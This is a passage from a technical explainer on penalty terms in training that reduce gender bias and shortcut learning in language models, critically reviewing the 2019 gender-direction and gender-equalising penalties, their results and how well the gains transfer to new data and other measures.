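# Loss penalties against gender bias and shortcuts in language models, and whether the gains hold on new data

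## What a penalty term does, and what counts as new data

A penalty term, or regulariser, is a quantity that engineers add to the number a machine-learning model minimises in training, so that the model keeps that quantity small while it learns its main task. Since 2019, researchers have used penalty terms on language models to weaken associations between gender and words such as job titles, and to stop models from relying on surface patterns, such as a single telltale word, instead of the meaning of a text. A penalty usually lowers the quantity it targets, because training minimises that quantity directly. The improvement is much less certain to persist when the text, the task or the measure changes.

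### Next-word prediction and its loss

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator". Training compares these probabilities with real text. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The average over many words is the cross-entropy loss. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters (its internal numbers) that would raise the loss fastest, and then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

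Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/80 would have a perplexity of 80, as if it were picking at random from 80 words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a rise is the usual sign that a penalty has damaged a language model.

A language model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space. Words with similar uses lie close together, and some directions in the space correspond to aspects of meaning, such as gender. Older systems gave each word one fixed embedding, but in current models the embedding changes with the surrounding sentence.

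Training often has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words from a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller dataset for a particular job, such as sorting comments into abusive and harmless. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) credits this pattern with moving the field away from building a separate model for each task. Researchers call what comes before fine-tuning "upstream" and what comes after it "downstream". They can add a penalty at either stage, but if they add it only upstream, its effect has to survive later training without it.

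### The penalised loss

The general form is short:

L = L_task + λR

L_task is the ordinary loss, R is the penalty term, and λ is the penalty weight, which some papers write as α. R must be a number that depends on the model's parameters, for instance through its embeddings or predicted probabilities, and must have a usable gradient. The survey by Gallegos and colleagues lists fifteen objectives for reducing social bias, most of them penalty terms of this form. The first gender penalties for language models date from 2019, as do penalties against shortcuts in tasks that compare two sentences.

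Each training step moves the parameters against ∇L_task + λ∇R. The first term improves prediction, the second reduces the penalty, and training settles where the two cancel. Suppose a toy model has one weight, b, on a suspect feature. The task loss is (b − 1)², so prediction is best at b = 1, and the penalty R is b². The penalty contributes a gradient of 2λb, which grows as the model relies more on the feature. The total loss is smallest at b = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the weight settles at 0.91, close to its unpenalized value of 1. With λ = 10, it settles at 0.09 and the task loss rises from 0 to 0.83, close to the loss of 1 from ignoring the feature altogether.

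Real networks can behave worse than this, because a large λ may increase what it is meant to reduce. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, trained a small model on news articles at several penalty weights. By one measure, the average gender skew of the words in its output fell from 0.51 without a penalty to 0.34 at λ = 0.5, then rose to 0.62 at λ = 1. They attributed the increase to instability in the model.

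Even with a well-chosen λ, a penalty on one feature can fail if another feature carries the same information. Suppose the toy model has a second weight, c, on a feature that always takes the same value as the suspect one, so that the task loss becomes (b + c − 1)². If only b is penalised, b = 0 and c = 1 bring both the task loss and the penalty to zero, whatever λ is. The penalty appears to have worked, but the predictions have not changed. Real data contains many such near-duplicates. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a hiring tool at Amazon that preferred men. Removing applicants' names did not help, since the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges.

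### Gender bias and shortcuts

Gender bias in this literature can mean that a model associates a word that ought to be neutral more closely with one gender. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, measured this with pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. In their example, a language model makes "doctor" about 5 per cent more probable after "He is a" than after "She is a", and "nurse" about 2 per cent less probable.

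Bias can also mean unequal error rates. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hiring classifier that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Gallegos and colleagues write the general requirement as |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε, which means that a statistic M may differ between groups G and G′ by no more than a small amount ε. M could be accuracy or the false positive rate, for example, depending on which errors matter.

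Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differs from it systematically. In their language example, the language model BERT scored above chance at picking the correct line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". Its performance dropped to chance once researchers removed such cues from the data.

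Ordinary training rewards both stereotypes and shortcuts because cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, not on how it arrived at that answer. If "she" follows "nurse" more often than "he" does in the training text, a model that reproduces the skew gets a lower loss than one that ignores it. Lu and colleagues found that gender bias grew as the loss fell during training, both in a language model and in a system for coreference resolution, the task of working out which person or thing a pronoun refers to.

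Training also favours shortcuts because they are simple. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that the standard training algorithms lean towards simple functions. A model may learn a shortcut even if it could, in principle, represent the right rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that a model with this capacity can do perfectly on fresh samples of complete worked problems and still fail on one step of such a problem in isolation, because a shorter rule fitted the training data equally well.

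Shortcuts and stereotypes are objectionable for different reasons. A shortcut fails on other data, and a suitable test will show the failure. But a stereotype may keep predicting well. Where most nurses are women, a model that expects "she" after "nurse" will usually be right on new text too. The *Introduction* to the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan gives a parallel from the courts. Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, yet judges are reluctant to give this weight in sentencing because they regard the young as less culpable. The textbook also distinguishes statistical bias, which means that an estimate is off on average, from bias in the social sense. A stereotype can be accurate as an estimate and still be socially objectionable.

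Accuracy therefore cannot determine how far a gender penalty should move a model, so someone has to choose the target. The goals Gallegos and colleagues list include making gendered words equally likely in a neutral context and matching how often a word appears alongside each group in a reference dataset. These two goals conflict when the reference data is skewed, because a penalty that moves the model towards equality also moves it away from the reference.

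### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

An intrinsic measure is a bias score that comes from a model's embeddings or word probabilities, apart from any application. The commonest for embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word w and two word lists A and B, it starts from

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where a runs over A, b runs over B, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If A holds male words and B female words, a positive value puts w on the male side. The test adds up these values for one set of words, career words for instance, subtracts the total for another set, such as family words, and rescales the result.

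An extrinsic measure comes from errors or decisions on a task. It might compare recall (the share of true cases that a system identifies) or precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) for women and men. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the contrasting term, "intrinsic", has broadened. It first referred to the geometry of embeddings, then also to the probabilities of stereotyped sentences, and some researchers now use it for any test they run before fine-tuning.

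Intrinsic scores are easy to compute, and researchers who use them generally hope that they predict bias in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this on hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish. They both reduced and increased the bias of the embeddings, then checked whether bias in coreference resolution and hate speech detection changed with it. The correlation was moderately high in a handful of conditions, but absent or negative in most.

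Mismatched word lists were part of the problem. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with words from the task tests and found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech. Results for fine-tuned language models are also mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) tested five models on predicting occupations from biographies and found that some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with the bias in the task and others less so. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a strong correlation on the same task that nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic score came from a different dataset. An intrinsic score can evidently be informative when the words, data and task match, but the extrinsic test is still needed to check that they do.

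### Changing the data instead

The main alternative to a penalty is counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the training text instead of the loss. It adds a copy of each training example with the gendered words swapped and everything else, including the correct answer, unchanged. *It's All in the Name* (2019) illustrates this with "the woman cleaned the kitchen", to which the method adds a matching sentence about a man. With both sentences in the corpus, gender no longer predicts who cleans kitchens, and learning the association no longer lowers the cross-entropy loss. Lu and colleagues, who proposed the method, write the enlarged dataset as D ∪ {(c(x), y)}, where c swaps the gendered words in input x and y is the unchanged answer.

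In one coreference system, augmentation cut the bias score by 66 per cent with almost no change in accuracy, while removing the gender component from the embeddings cut it by 32 per cent. In a small language model, swapping every gendered word cut bias by 85 per cent and raised perplexity from 83.39 to 83.63. A more careful version, which avoids changing "Queen Elizabeth" to "King Elizabeth", cut bias by 46 per cent. The 85 per cent figure probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers built their test sentences with the same swap.

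Augmentation doubles the training set, and blindly swapping gendered words produces nonsense such as "he gave birth", as the literature review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out. A penalty needs no extra text, but it needs a formula for the bias and a search for a workable λ.

### Four meanings of "new data"

Saying that a reduction "holds on new data" can mean that it holds on fresh samples from the same source, on another dataset for the same task, on another task after further training, or on a measure that the penalty did not target. A reduction that holds in one of these cases may not hold in another.

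Testing on fresh samples means setting aside a random part of a dataset before training. This catches a model that has memorised its examples but misses shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where each shape always appeared in the same corners. It did very well on fresh images from that source, but no better than guessing when the shapes moved. Fresh samples can also hide an improvement. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics, allowing progressively more written reasoning, and found that accuracy on other topics could keep rising well after accuracy on the training topics had levelled off.

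Another dataset for the same task is an out-of-distribution test if it really differs from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. Testing it on a second dataset that contained the same token would not have exposed this shortcut.

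Further training may also restore the old association, because the new loss may reward it. Lu and colleagues removed the gender component from a set of embeddings, then trained a coreference system that kept adjusting them. The trained system's bias was only 15 per cent lower than without the removal. Removing the gender component again after training changed the results, so they concluded that the system had relearned it.

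The last case keeps the model the same and changes the measure of bias. Lum and colleagues ran three standard tests of gender and occupation bias on seven instruction-tuned models (models fine-tuned to follow requests), then had the same models write bedtime stories, user profiles and exercises for learners of English. The model that looked least biased on the standard tests was also least biased on the writing tasks only about as often as expected by chance, and results on the three writing tasks barely agreed with one another. The study did not test a penalty, so it is evidence against the measures and not direct evidence about any training method. But a penalty reduces one chosen quantity, so it depends especially on that quantity being a good measure of bias. In 2019, Bordia and Bowman thought it highly likely that their penalised models still held significant bias that their own measure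 could not detect.

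## 2019: the first gender penalties for language models

Researchers at New York University published two gender penalties for language models in the summer of 2019, both at student research workshops. Bordia and Bowman penalised the gender component of a model's word embeddings, adapting a 2016 method for editing embeddings after training. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (Qian, Muaz and colleagues, 2019) penalised the gap between the probabilities of paired words such as "he" and "she".

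### Gender as a direction

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a widely used embedding of words from Google News. The embedding represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers, which the researchers scaled to length 1. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction along which every other word has a position. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were furthest towards "he". These positions agreed moderately with American crowd workers' judgements of how stereotyped each occupation was (a rank correlation of 0.51), and closely with the positions in a second embedding, built by another algorithm from web pages (0.81).

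A single pair of words gives an unreliable gender direction because words have other uses. For example, people also "man" a station and "grandfather" a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John", and computed the difference between the two word vectors in each pair. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences, while ten random vectors showed no such dominant direction. The researchers took this dominant direction, g, to represent gender.

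The gender component of a neutral word w is then (w · g)g. Their "hard" method subtracts it and rescales what is left to length 1. A further step places gendered pairs symmetrically, so that "babysit" ends up as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". They also gave a "soft" method, which looks for a transformation T of the whole embedding that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W holds the embeddings of all words, N holds those of the neutral words, and B is the gender direction. The first term grows when the similarities between words change, and the second grows with the gender component of the neutral words. This is already a penalised loss, but its main task is to preserve an existing embedding rather than predict text.

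Crowd workers tested the result by rating generated word pairs that stood in the same relation as "she" and "he". They judged 19 per cent of the top 150 pairs stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6 per cent after it. Soft debiasing removed less bias. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

The analogies are weaker evidence than they seem. The procedure could not return the same word for both genders, so it could never pair "doctor" with "doctor". *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) argues that problems in how researchers implemented and used analogies may have distorted the picture of bias in embeddings. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) attributes the analogy in the 2016 title to the similarity between the embeddings of "man" and "woman". Subtracting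 "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" barely changes the result, so if the rules exclude "computer programmer" as an answer, the procedure has to return a nearby word. The positions of occupations along the gender direction do not depend on analogies, so this objection does not apply to them.

### The gender-direction penalty

Bordia and Bowman replaced the first term of the soft method with next-word prediction, so the model learns its embeddings and reduces their gender component at the same time.

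For each gendered pair with embeddings uᵢ and vᵢ, they compute the half-difference (uᵢ − vᵢ)/2, which runs from the midpoint of the pair to one of its words. They stack the half-differences as the rows of a matrix C and take its singular value decomposition, C = UΣV. This yields a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation in the half-differences each accounts for. They keep the first k directions, enough to cover 50 per cent of the variation, and call the result B. If N now holds the embeddings of the neutral words as rows, the product NB gives each neutral word's coordinates along the gender directions, and the penalty is the sum of their squares:

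L_B = λ‖NB‖² = λ Σ_w Σ_j (w · b_j)²

In a two-dimensional example, "he" is (0.8, 0.3) and "she" is (−0.6, 0.3). Their half-difference is (0.7, 0), so the gender direction is the horizontal axis. If "nurse" is (−0.4, 0.9), its squared gender component is 0.16, and with λ = 0.5 it adds 0.08 to the loss. The gradient of the penalty pushes the −0.4 towards zero, while only the prediction loss can change the 0.9.

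Two features of the formula give the model some freedom in how it lowers the penalty. Bordia and Bowman recompute N and C at every iteration, so the gender direction changes as the embeddings change. They also use the embeddings at their actual length, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had scaled them to length 1. A model can therefore lower the penalty by shortening the embeddings of neutral words, without changing their angle to the gender direction.

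A larger gap is that Bordia and Bowman report results only for penalising the input embeddings, which represent the words the model reads. The models use a separate set of output embeddings to score possible next words, and penalising both sets raised perplexity much more than penalising either alone, so they left the output embeddings unpenalised. They acknowledge that the output embeddings and other parameters can still learn the bias, which is the same problem as the unpenalised second feature in the toy model above.

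Later work applied the idea to models whose embeddings change with the sentence. According to *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), Kaneko and Bollegala fine-tuned BERT and similar models in 2021 with a loss that penalised alignment between profession words and a gender direction, and added a second term to preserve meaning.

### Results on three corpora

Bordia and Bowman trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads text word by word and keeps a running summary of it. They trained the models on three datasets: Penn Treebank, which is largely news; WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles about twice as large; and a 1 per cent sample of the CNN/Daily Mail news collection. They then generated a million words from each model and counted which words appeared near male and female ones.

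A word's score is log(P(w|f)/P(w|m)), where P(w|f) is its rate near female words and P(w|m) is its rate near male words, both adjusted for how common each group is. A score of zero means no skew. One version counts the ten words on each side equally, while the other counts the whole context with weights that shrink by 5 per cent per word of distance. The mean skew is the average of the absolute scores. Bordia and Bowman also fitted a line to predict each word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text. The slope, β, shows how far the model reproduces the particular skews in its training text.

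| Corpus | λ | Mean skew, fixed window | Mean skew, distance-weighted | β, fixed window | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0 | 0.74 | 2.23 | 0.40 | 62.56 |
| | 0.01 | 0.63 | 2.56 | 0.31 | 62.83 |
| | 1 | 0.84 | 2.42 | 0.38 | 62.63 |
| WikiText-2 | 0 | 0.70 | 3.48 | 0.29 | 67.67 |
| | 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.88 | 0.20 | 67.78 |
| | 1 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 0.27 | 69.56 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 118.01 |
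| | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 116.19 |
| | 1 | 0.62 | 1.71 | 0.21 | 120.55 |

The middle row for each corpus shows the penalty weight with the lowest fixed-window skew. As the weight increases, skew falls and then rises on the other two corpora, as it does on CNN/Daily Mail. If the logarithms are natural, the CNN/Daily Mail figures mean that a typical word was 1.67 times as common around one gender as around the other without a penalty, 1.40 times at λ = 0.5 and 1.86 times at λ = 1.

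On two of the three corpora, whether the penalty reduced the average skew depends on how one weights the neighbouring words. The distance-weighted score on CNN/Daily Mail rises from 0.43 to 0.79 at the penalty weight that looks best in the fixed window, and on Penn Treebank every penalised model scores worse than the unpenalised one. Bordia and Bowman write that the weighted results follow the same pattern as the fixed-window results, but their figures show this only on WikiText-2.

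They recommend the slope β over the mean skew, and the penalty looks better by that measure. At λ = 0.5 on CNN/Daily Mail, β falls from 0.22 to 0.14 with the fixed window and from 0.29 to 0.20 with distance weighting. A lower slope together with a higher mean skew suggests that the generated words are still strongly gendered, but less often in the way the training text was. The model may have unlearned some stereotypes, or it may be placing gendered words more erratically, since noise also flattens the slope.

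Instability from a large λ is also a doubtful explanation for the Penn Treebank results. Skew was highest at λ = 1, but perplexity was 62.63, almost the same as without the penalty. Each setting has only one figure and no range, so some of the rise and fall may be chance variation between training runs.

The penalty's effect on individual words was also uneven. "Crying" scored 0.70 towards women in text from the unpenalised CNN/Daily Mail model, 0.19 at λ = 0.1, 0.57 at λ = 0.5 and 0.87 at λ = 1. "Leadership" went from 0.74 towards men to 0.28, 0.68 and 0.99 at the same values of λ. Bordia and Bowman chose to discuss these words partly because they showed a prominent effect, so the penalty is unlikely to have worked better on the typical word.

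### The gender-equalising penalty

Qian and colleagues left the embeddings alone and worked on the model's output. Gonen and Goldberg had just shown that gender remains recoverable from embeddings after projection, which made a purely geometric remedy look insufficient. At each position t in the training text, their penalty is

L_B(t) = (1/G) Σᵢ |log(p(fᵢ)/p(mᵢ))|

where fᵢ and mᵢ are the female and male words of pair i, p is the model's probability for each as the next word, and G is the number of pairs. The training loss adds λL_B(t) to the cross-entropy at every position. The term is zero when the two words of every pair are equally likely. It compares "congressman" only with "congresswoman" and "actor" only with "actress", so it does not directly affect how likely the model is to write about politicians or about actors.

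Suppose there is one pair, λ is 0.5, and the next word in the training text is "he". The table compares a model that favours "he" with one that splits the same total probability evenly.

| | p(he) = 0.06, p(she) = 0.02 | 0.04 each |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln 0.06 = 2.81 | −ln 0.04 = 3.22 |
| Penalty | ln 3 = 1.10 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.5 × penalty | 3.36 | 3.22 |

Plain cross-entropy is lower for the model that favours "he", the right answer, but the penalised loss is lower for the model that splits its probability evenly between "he" and "she".

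In real text, the same context can be followed by "he" or "she". Suppose one of the two always follows a given context, and "he" follows in a share q of cases, where q is above one half. Minimising cross-entropy alone gives "he" a probability of q. Adding the absolute-value penalty with weight λ lowers the best probability to q − λ, or to one half if q − λ is lower than that. If q is 0.7, a weight of 0.1 lowers the probability to 0.6, and any weight of 0.2 or more makes "he" and "she" equally likely. The squared gender-direction penalty cannot make them exactly equal in the toy model, because its gradient shrinks with the gender component, while the gradient of an absolute value stays the same size all the way to zero.

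The experiments used a list of 223 pairs, so each pair gets only 1/223 of the penalty, but the penalty applies at every position, including those where a gendered word is very unlikely. If a pair makes up a fraction m of the next words in some context, the best share for "he" within the pair is q − λ/(223m), again with a floor of one half. With λ = 0.1, the share shifts by only 0.004 for a pair that makes up a tenth of the next words, but by up to 0.45 for one that makes up a thousandth, which is enough to equalise all but the most lopsided pairs. A small λ should therefore mainly affect gendered words that the model would rarely produce anyway. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats each context separately, while a real network shares its parameters across contexts.

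Later losses have the same aim but make different comparisons. *LFTF* (2025) fine-tunes part of a large language model with opposing loss terms for "he" and "she" after a prompt that names a profession. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) instead varies the demographic word in the prompt and penalises differences between the resulting predictions over the whole vocabulary.

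### The two penalties compared

Qian and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs on about 8 million words from the Daily Mail, starting from pretrained embeddings. They compared their penalty with counterfactual data augmentation and with the gender-direction penalty, whose λ they tuned themselves.

Their occupation score adapts the sentence templates of Lu and colleagues. They give the model a prompt such as "The doctor is a" and average |log(p(fᵢ)/p(mᵢ))| over all pairs of female and male words (fᵢ, mᵢ) and a list of occupations. The embedding score compares an occupation word's distance from each male word with its distance from the female counterpart. For the co-occurrence scores, they generated 10,000 documents of 500 words from each model and counted which neutral words appeared near male and female ones. The raw score uses the plain counts, and the normalised score corrects for how often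 each gender appears overall.

| Model | Occupation bias | Embedding bias | Co-occurrence, raw | Co-occurrence, normalised | Male words per female word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.447 | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.282 | 1.415 | 117.8 |
| Gender-direction penalty | 1.861 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.329 | 1.028 | 114.4 |
| Data augmentation | 0.703 | 0.268 | 0.208 | 0.149 | 1.037 | 118.0 |
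| Equalising, λ = 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.492 | 0.245 | 1.445 | 118.6 |
| Equalising, λ = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.459 | 0.208 | 1.463 | 118.7 |
| Equalising, λ = 1 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.218 | 0.153 | 1.049 | 121.0 |
| Equalising, λ = 0.5, with augmentation | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.205 | 0.145 | 1.012 | 118.0 |

The gender-direction penalty lowered bias in the embeddings, which it acts on directly, by 29 per cent. Occupation bias in the model's predictions rose by the same percentage, as would be expected if the unpenalised parameters had taken over the association. The raw co-occurrence score also fell, but the penalised model mentioned men and women about equally often, which by itself brings the raw counts closer together. After correction for this, the bias is higher than without the penalty, which leaves lower perplexity as the only clear gain.

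Augmentation halved occupation bias and did slightly better than the equalising penalty at λ = 1 on both co-occurrence scores, with almost no increase in perplexity. Combining augmentation with the penalty gave the lowest bias on every score. Because some bias remained after augmentation alone, Qian and colleagues conclude that a model needs constraints as well as balanced data. But their models started from embeddings trained on other text, which may have carried gender associations, so the experiment does not show what balanced data could do alone.

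### How far the zero can be trusted

The most striking result, an occupation bias of zero, is weak evidence because the occupation score uses nearly the same formula as the penalty. Both average the absolute log-ratio over gendered pairs, but the penalty does so at every position in the training text and the score only after prompts about occupations. The drop in the score confirms little more than that the optimisation worked and that its effect extends to those prompts.

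The generated text is a more independent test, and at low weights its bias fell much less than the occupation score. At λ = 0.01 occupation bias had fallen by 92 per cent, but raw co-occurrence bias had fallen by only 7 per cent. At λ = 0.1 the falls were 99 and 14 per cent, and the model still wrote 1.46 male words for every female one, slightly more than without a penalty. The calculation above suggests why. After "The doctor is a", most of the 223 pairs are improbable, so a light penalty can equalise them, and the occupation score counts every pair alike. In running text a few common words such as "he" and "she" dominate, and shifting those takes a larger λ. The figures that best support the method are those at λ = 1, where raw co-occurrence bias in the generated text was down 59 per cent and the normalised score was down 46 per cent.

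Qian and colleagues also ran the occupation test in reverse, comparing the probability of "doctor" after "He is a" and after "She is a". This is a fairer test because the penalty does not act on the probabilities of occupation words. The penalty cut the score from 97.8 to 1.0 at λ = 1, while augmentation cut it to 56.8 and the gender-direction penalty raised it to 108.7. The scale is puzzling, though. The formula describes an average log-ratio, and an average of 97.8 would mean that an occupation was typically some 10⁴² times likelier after one gender than after the other. The figures are probably totals, and only the relative changes are safe to use.

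### Dependence on word pairs

Both penalties need a list of gendered word pairs. One uses the list to find the gender direction, and the other uses it to decide which probabilities to equalise. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of pair matters by scoring 320 professions against each of the ten pairs from 2016. With the two measures closest to the gender-direction penalty, only about a quarter of professions leaned the same way for every pair. On one of these measures, "surgeon" leaned male with the pair "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". Small changes to the scored word could also reverse the result. With "she" and "he", another measure put "surgeon" on the male side and "surgeons" on the female side.

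Using many pairs at once, as Bordia and Bowman did, should even out some of this, but the result also depends on how the words are paired. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) shuffled the pairings of the 2016 gender words. The single dominant direction disappeared, both in embeddings of *New York Times* articles and in the original Google News embedding. Without a dominant direction, Bordia and Bowman's rule of covering half the variation would keep more directions, and the penalty would remove more information unrelated to gender.

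The lists of gendered word pairs also differ between corpora, with 15 pairs for Penn Treebank and 28 for CNN/Daily Mail, so the penalty targets something slightly different in each. All three lists put "wife" with the male words and "husband" with the female ones. This doesn't affect the penalty, because swapping the words in a pair only reverses the sign of the half-difference between their vectors, which stays on the same line. It would distort the bias scores if the same lists were used to count gendered words.

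Some gendered words have no counterpart. Qian and colleagues give "pregnant" as an example and note that no method built on word pairs handles such words properly.

### Contexts that settle the gender

The equalising penalty applies even when the sentence has already established the gender. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) contrasts "The salesperson laughed because", where neither "he" nor "she" should be favoured, with "The king laughed because", where "he" should be much more likely. The penalty pushes the two pronouns towards equal probability in both. By the rough calculation above, it does little harm where a pronoun is very likely to come next, because the prediction loss outweighs it, and more harm where a gendered word is possible but uncommon. Qian and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested that future work develop a version that takes account of context.

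Their scores could not have revealed such damage. A model that treated the two words in every gendered pair, such as "king" and "queen", as the same word would score a perfect zero for both kinds of occupation bias and for embedding bias. Its perplexity would rise only slightly. The rise from 117.8 to 121.0 amounts to 0.026 of extra loss per word. Losing the distinction between "he" and "she" adds at most about 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to the loss on each gendered word, if the model could previously tell which was right and now has to guess. If one word in 26 were gendered, a complete loss of the distinction would account for the whole rise. The combined method had no such rise, which is evidence against damage on this scale, at least in that model. Comparing the probabilities of "himself" and "herself" after sentences about kings and queens would have been a direct check.

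### Repeating the training is not a transfer test

Bordia and Bowman present their three corpora as replications that led to similar conclusions. For each corpus, however, they trained a new model with its own pair list and measured bias in the text that model generated. This tests whether the method works on more than one corpus, but not whether a model penalised on news stays less biased on encyclopedia articles or other text it was not trained on. The best λ in the fixed window also varied, from 0.01 on two corpora to 0.5 on the third. Anyone applying the penalty to new data would therefore have to search for λ again, using a bias score that may be misleading.

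Qian and colleagues came closest to an outside replication. They applied the gender-direction penalty to a different LSTM, using a larger sample of the same newspaper collection. Of their scores, normalised co-occurrence is most like Bordia and Bowman's fixed-window skew. The skew fell at the best penalty weight in the original study, but the normalised score rose in the repeat. The scores are not identical and the models differ in several ways, but the reduction did not hold under even this modest change of conditions.

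## From 2019: testing penalised models with other measures

A penalty can lower the score it targets while bias remains, as the conflicting scores in the 2019 experiments suggested. The model may still encode gender in a form that the penalty does not detect but another classifier can recover. Researchers have tested for this by training new classifiers on debiased models. The model may also still treat men and women differently in ways the score does not measure, so researchers have applied several measures to the same model.

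### Gender without the gender direction

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two sets of debiased word embeddings. One came from the hard method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which subtracts the gender component of neutral words after training. The other, GN-GloVe, was trained with a modified loss, which is closer to a gender penalty. The extra terms in this loss push gender information into the last coordinate of each embedding, which users can then drop, and make the other coordinates of neutral words perpendicular to the gender direction.

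For each set, Gonen and Goldberg picked the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that leaned most towards "she" in the embeddings without debiasing, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They sorted the debiased embeddings of these words into two clusters by distance alone and checked how well the clusters matched the original leanings. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words to predict which way each had leaned, and tested it on the other 4,000, where guessing would be right half the time.

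| Embeddings | Clustering accuracy before debiasing | After | Classifier accuracy before debiasing | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard method | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

A little algebra explains why so much survives. The similarity of two words w and v of length 1 is

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + the contribution of all other directions

where g is the gender direction. Removing the gender components deletes only the first product. If each word has a gender component of 0.2, their similarity falls by just 0.04. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Among professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and its number of male-leaning neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 with the hard method, and from 0.820 to 0.792 with GN-GloVe.

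These accuracies probably overstate how well gender can be recovered from a typical word, since the tests used the most biased words in the vocabulary. The clusters may also partly reflect subject matter. The female-leaning words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male-leaning ones "rookie" and "training camp", so an algorithm that separated sport from clothing and childcare would already do well. This makes the problem harder to fix, because removing the remaining gender signal would also remove some of the topic. Bordia and Bowman's gender-direction penalty targets the same component of the embeddings and is open to the same objection, although Gonen and Goldberg did not test it.

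### The adversarial term

Instead of penalising one direction, engineers can penalise whatever a second classifier manages to recover. An encoder h turns a text x into a representation, a classifier c uses the representation to predict the task label y, and an adversary a uses it to predict a protected attribute z, such as the writer's gender. Training solves

min over h and c, max over a, of Σ [L(c(h(x)), y) − λL(a(h(x)), z)]

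where L is the cross-entropy loss. The adversary appears only in the subtracted term, so maximising over a means making its predictions as accurate as possible. Minimising over h makes them as inaccurate as possible while keeping the main task's loss low. In the notation L_task + λR, the penalty R is minus the adversary's loss. In practice, a single training pass can do both jobs: the adversary learns from its ordinary gradient, and the encoder receives the same gradient multiplied by −λ.

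With two equally common groups, an adversary that can only guess has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Reaching that value does not prove that the encoder has removed the information. The encoder changes throughout training, so the adversary may fail because it has not yet adapted to a change in how the information is encoded.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested for this by freezing the encoder after training and fitting a new classifier to its representations, with the same design and training data as the adversary. The main task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, as judged by its emojis, or whether it mentioned another user. The race labels came from an earlier system that inferred them from location and wording. Each attribute had two equally common values, and the adversary's accuracy stayed near 50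 per cent during training.

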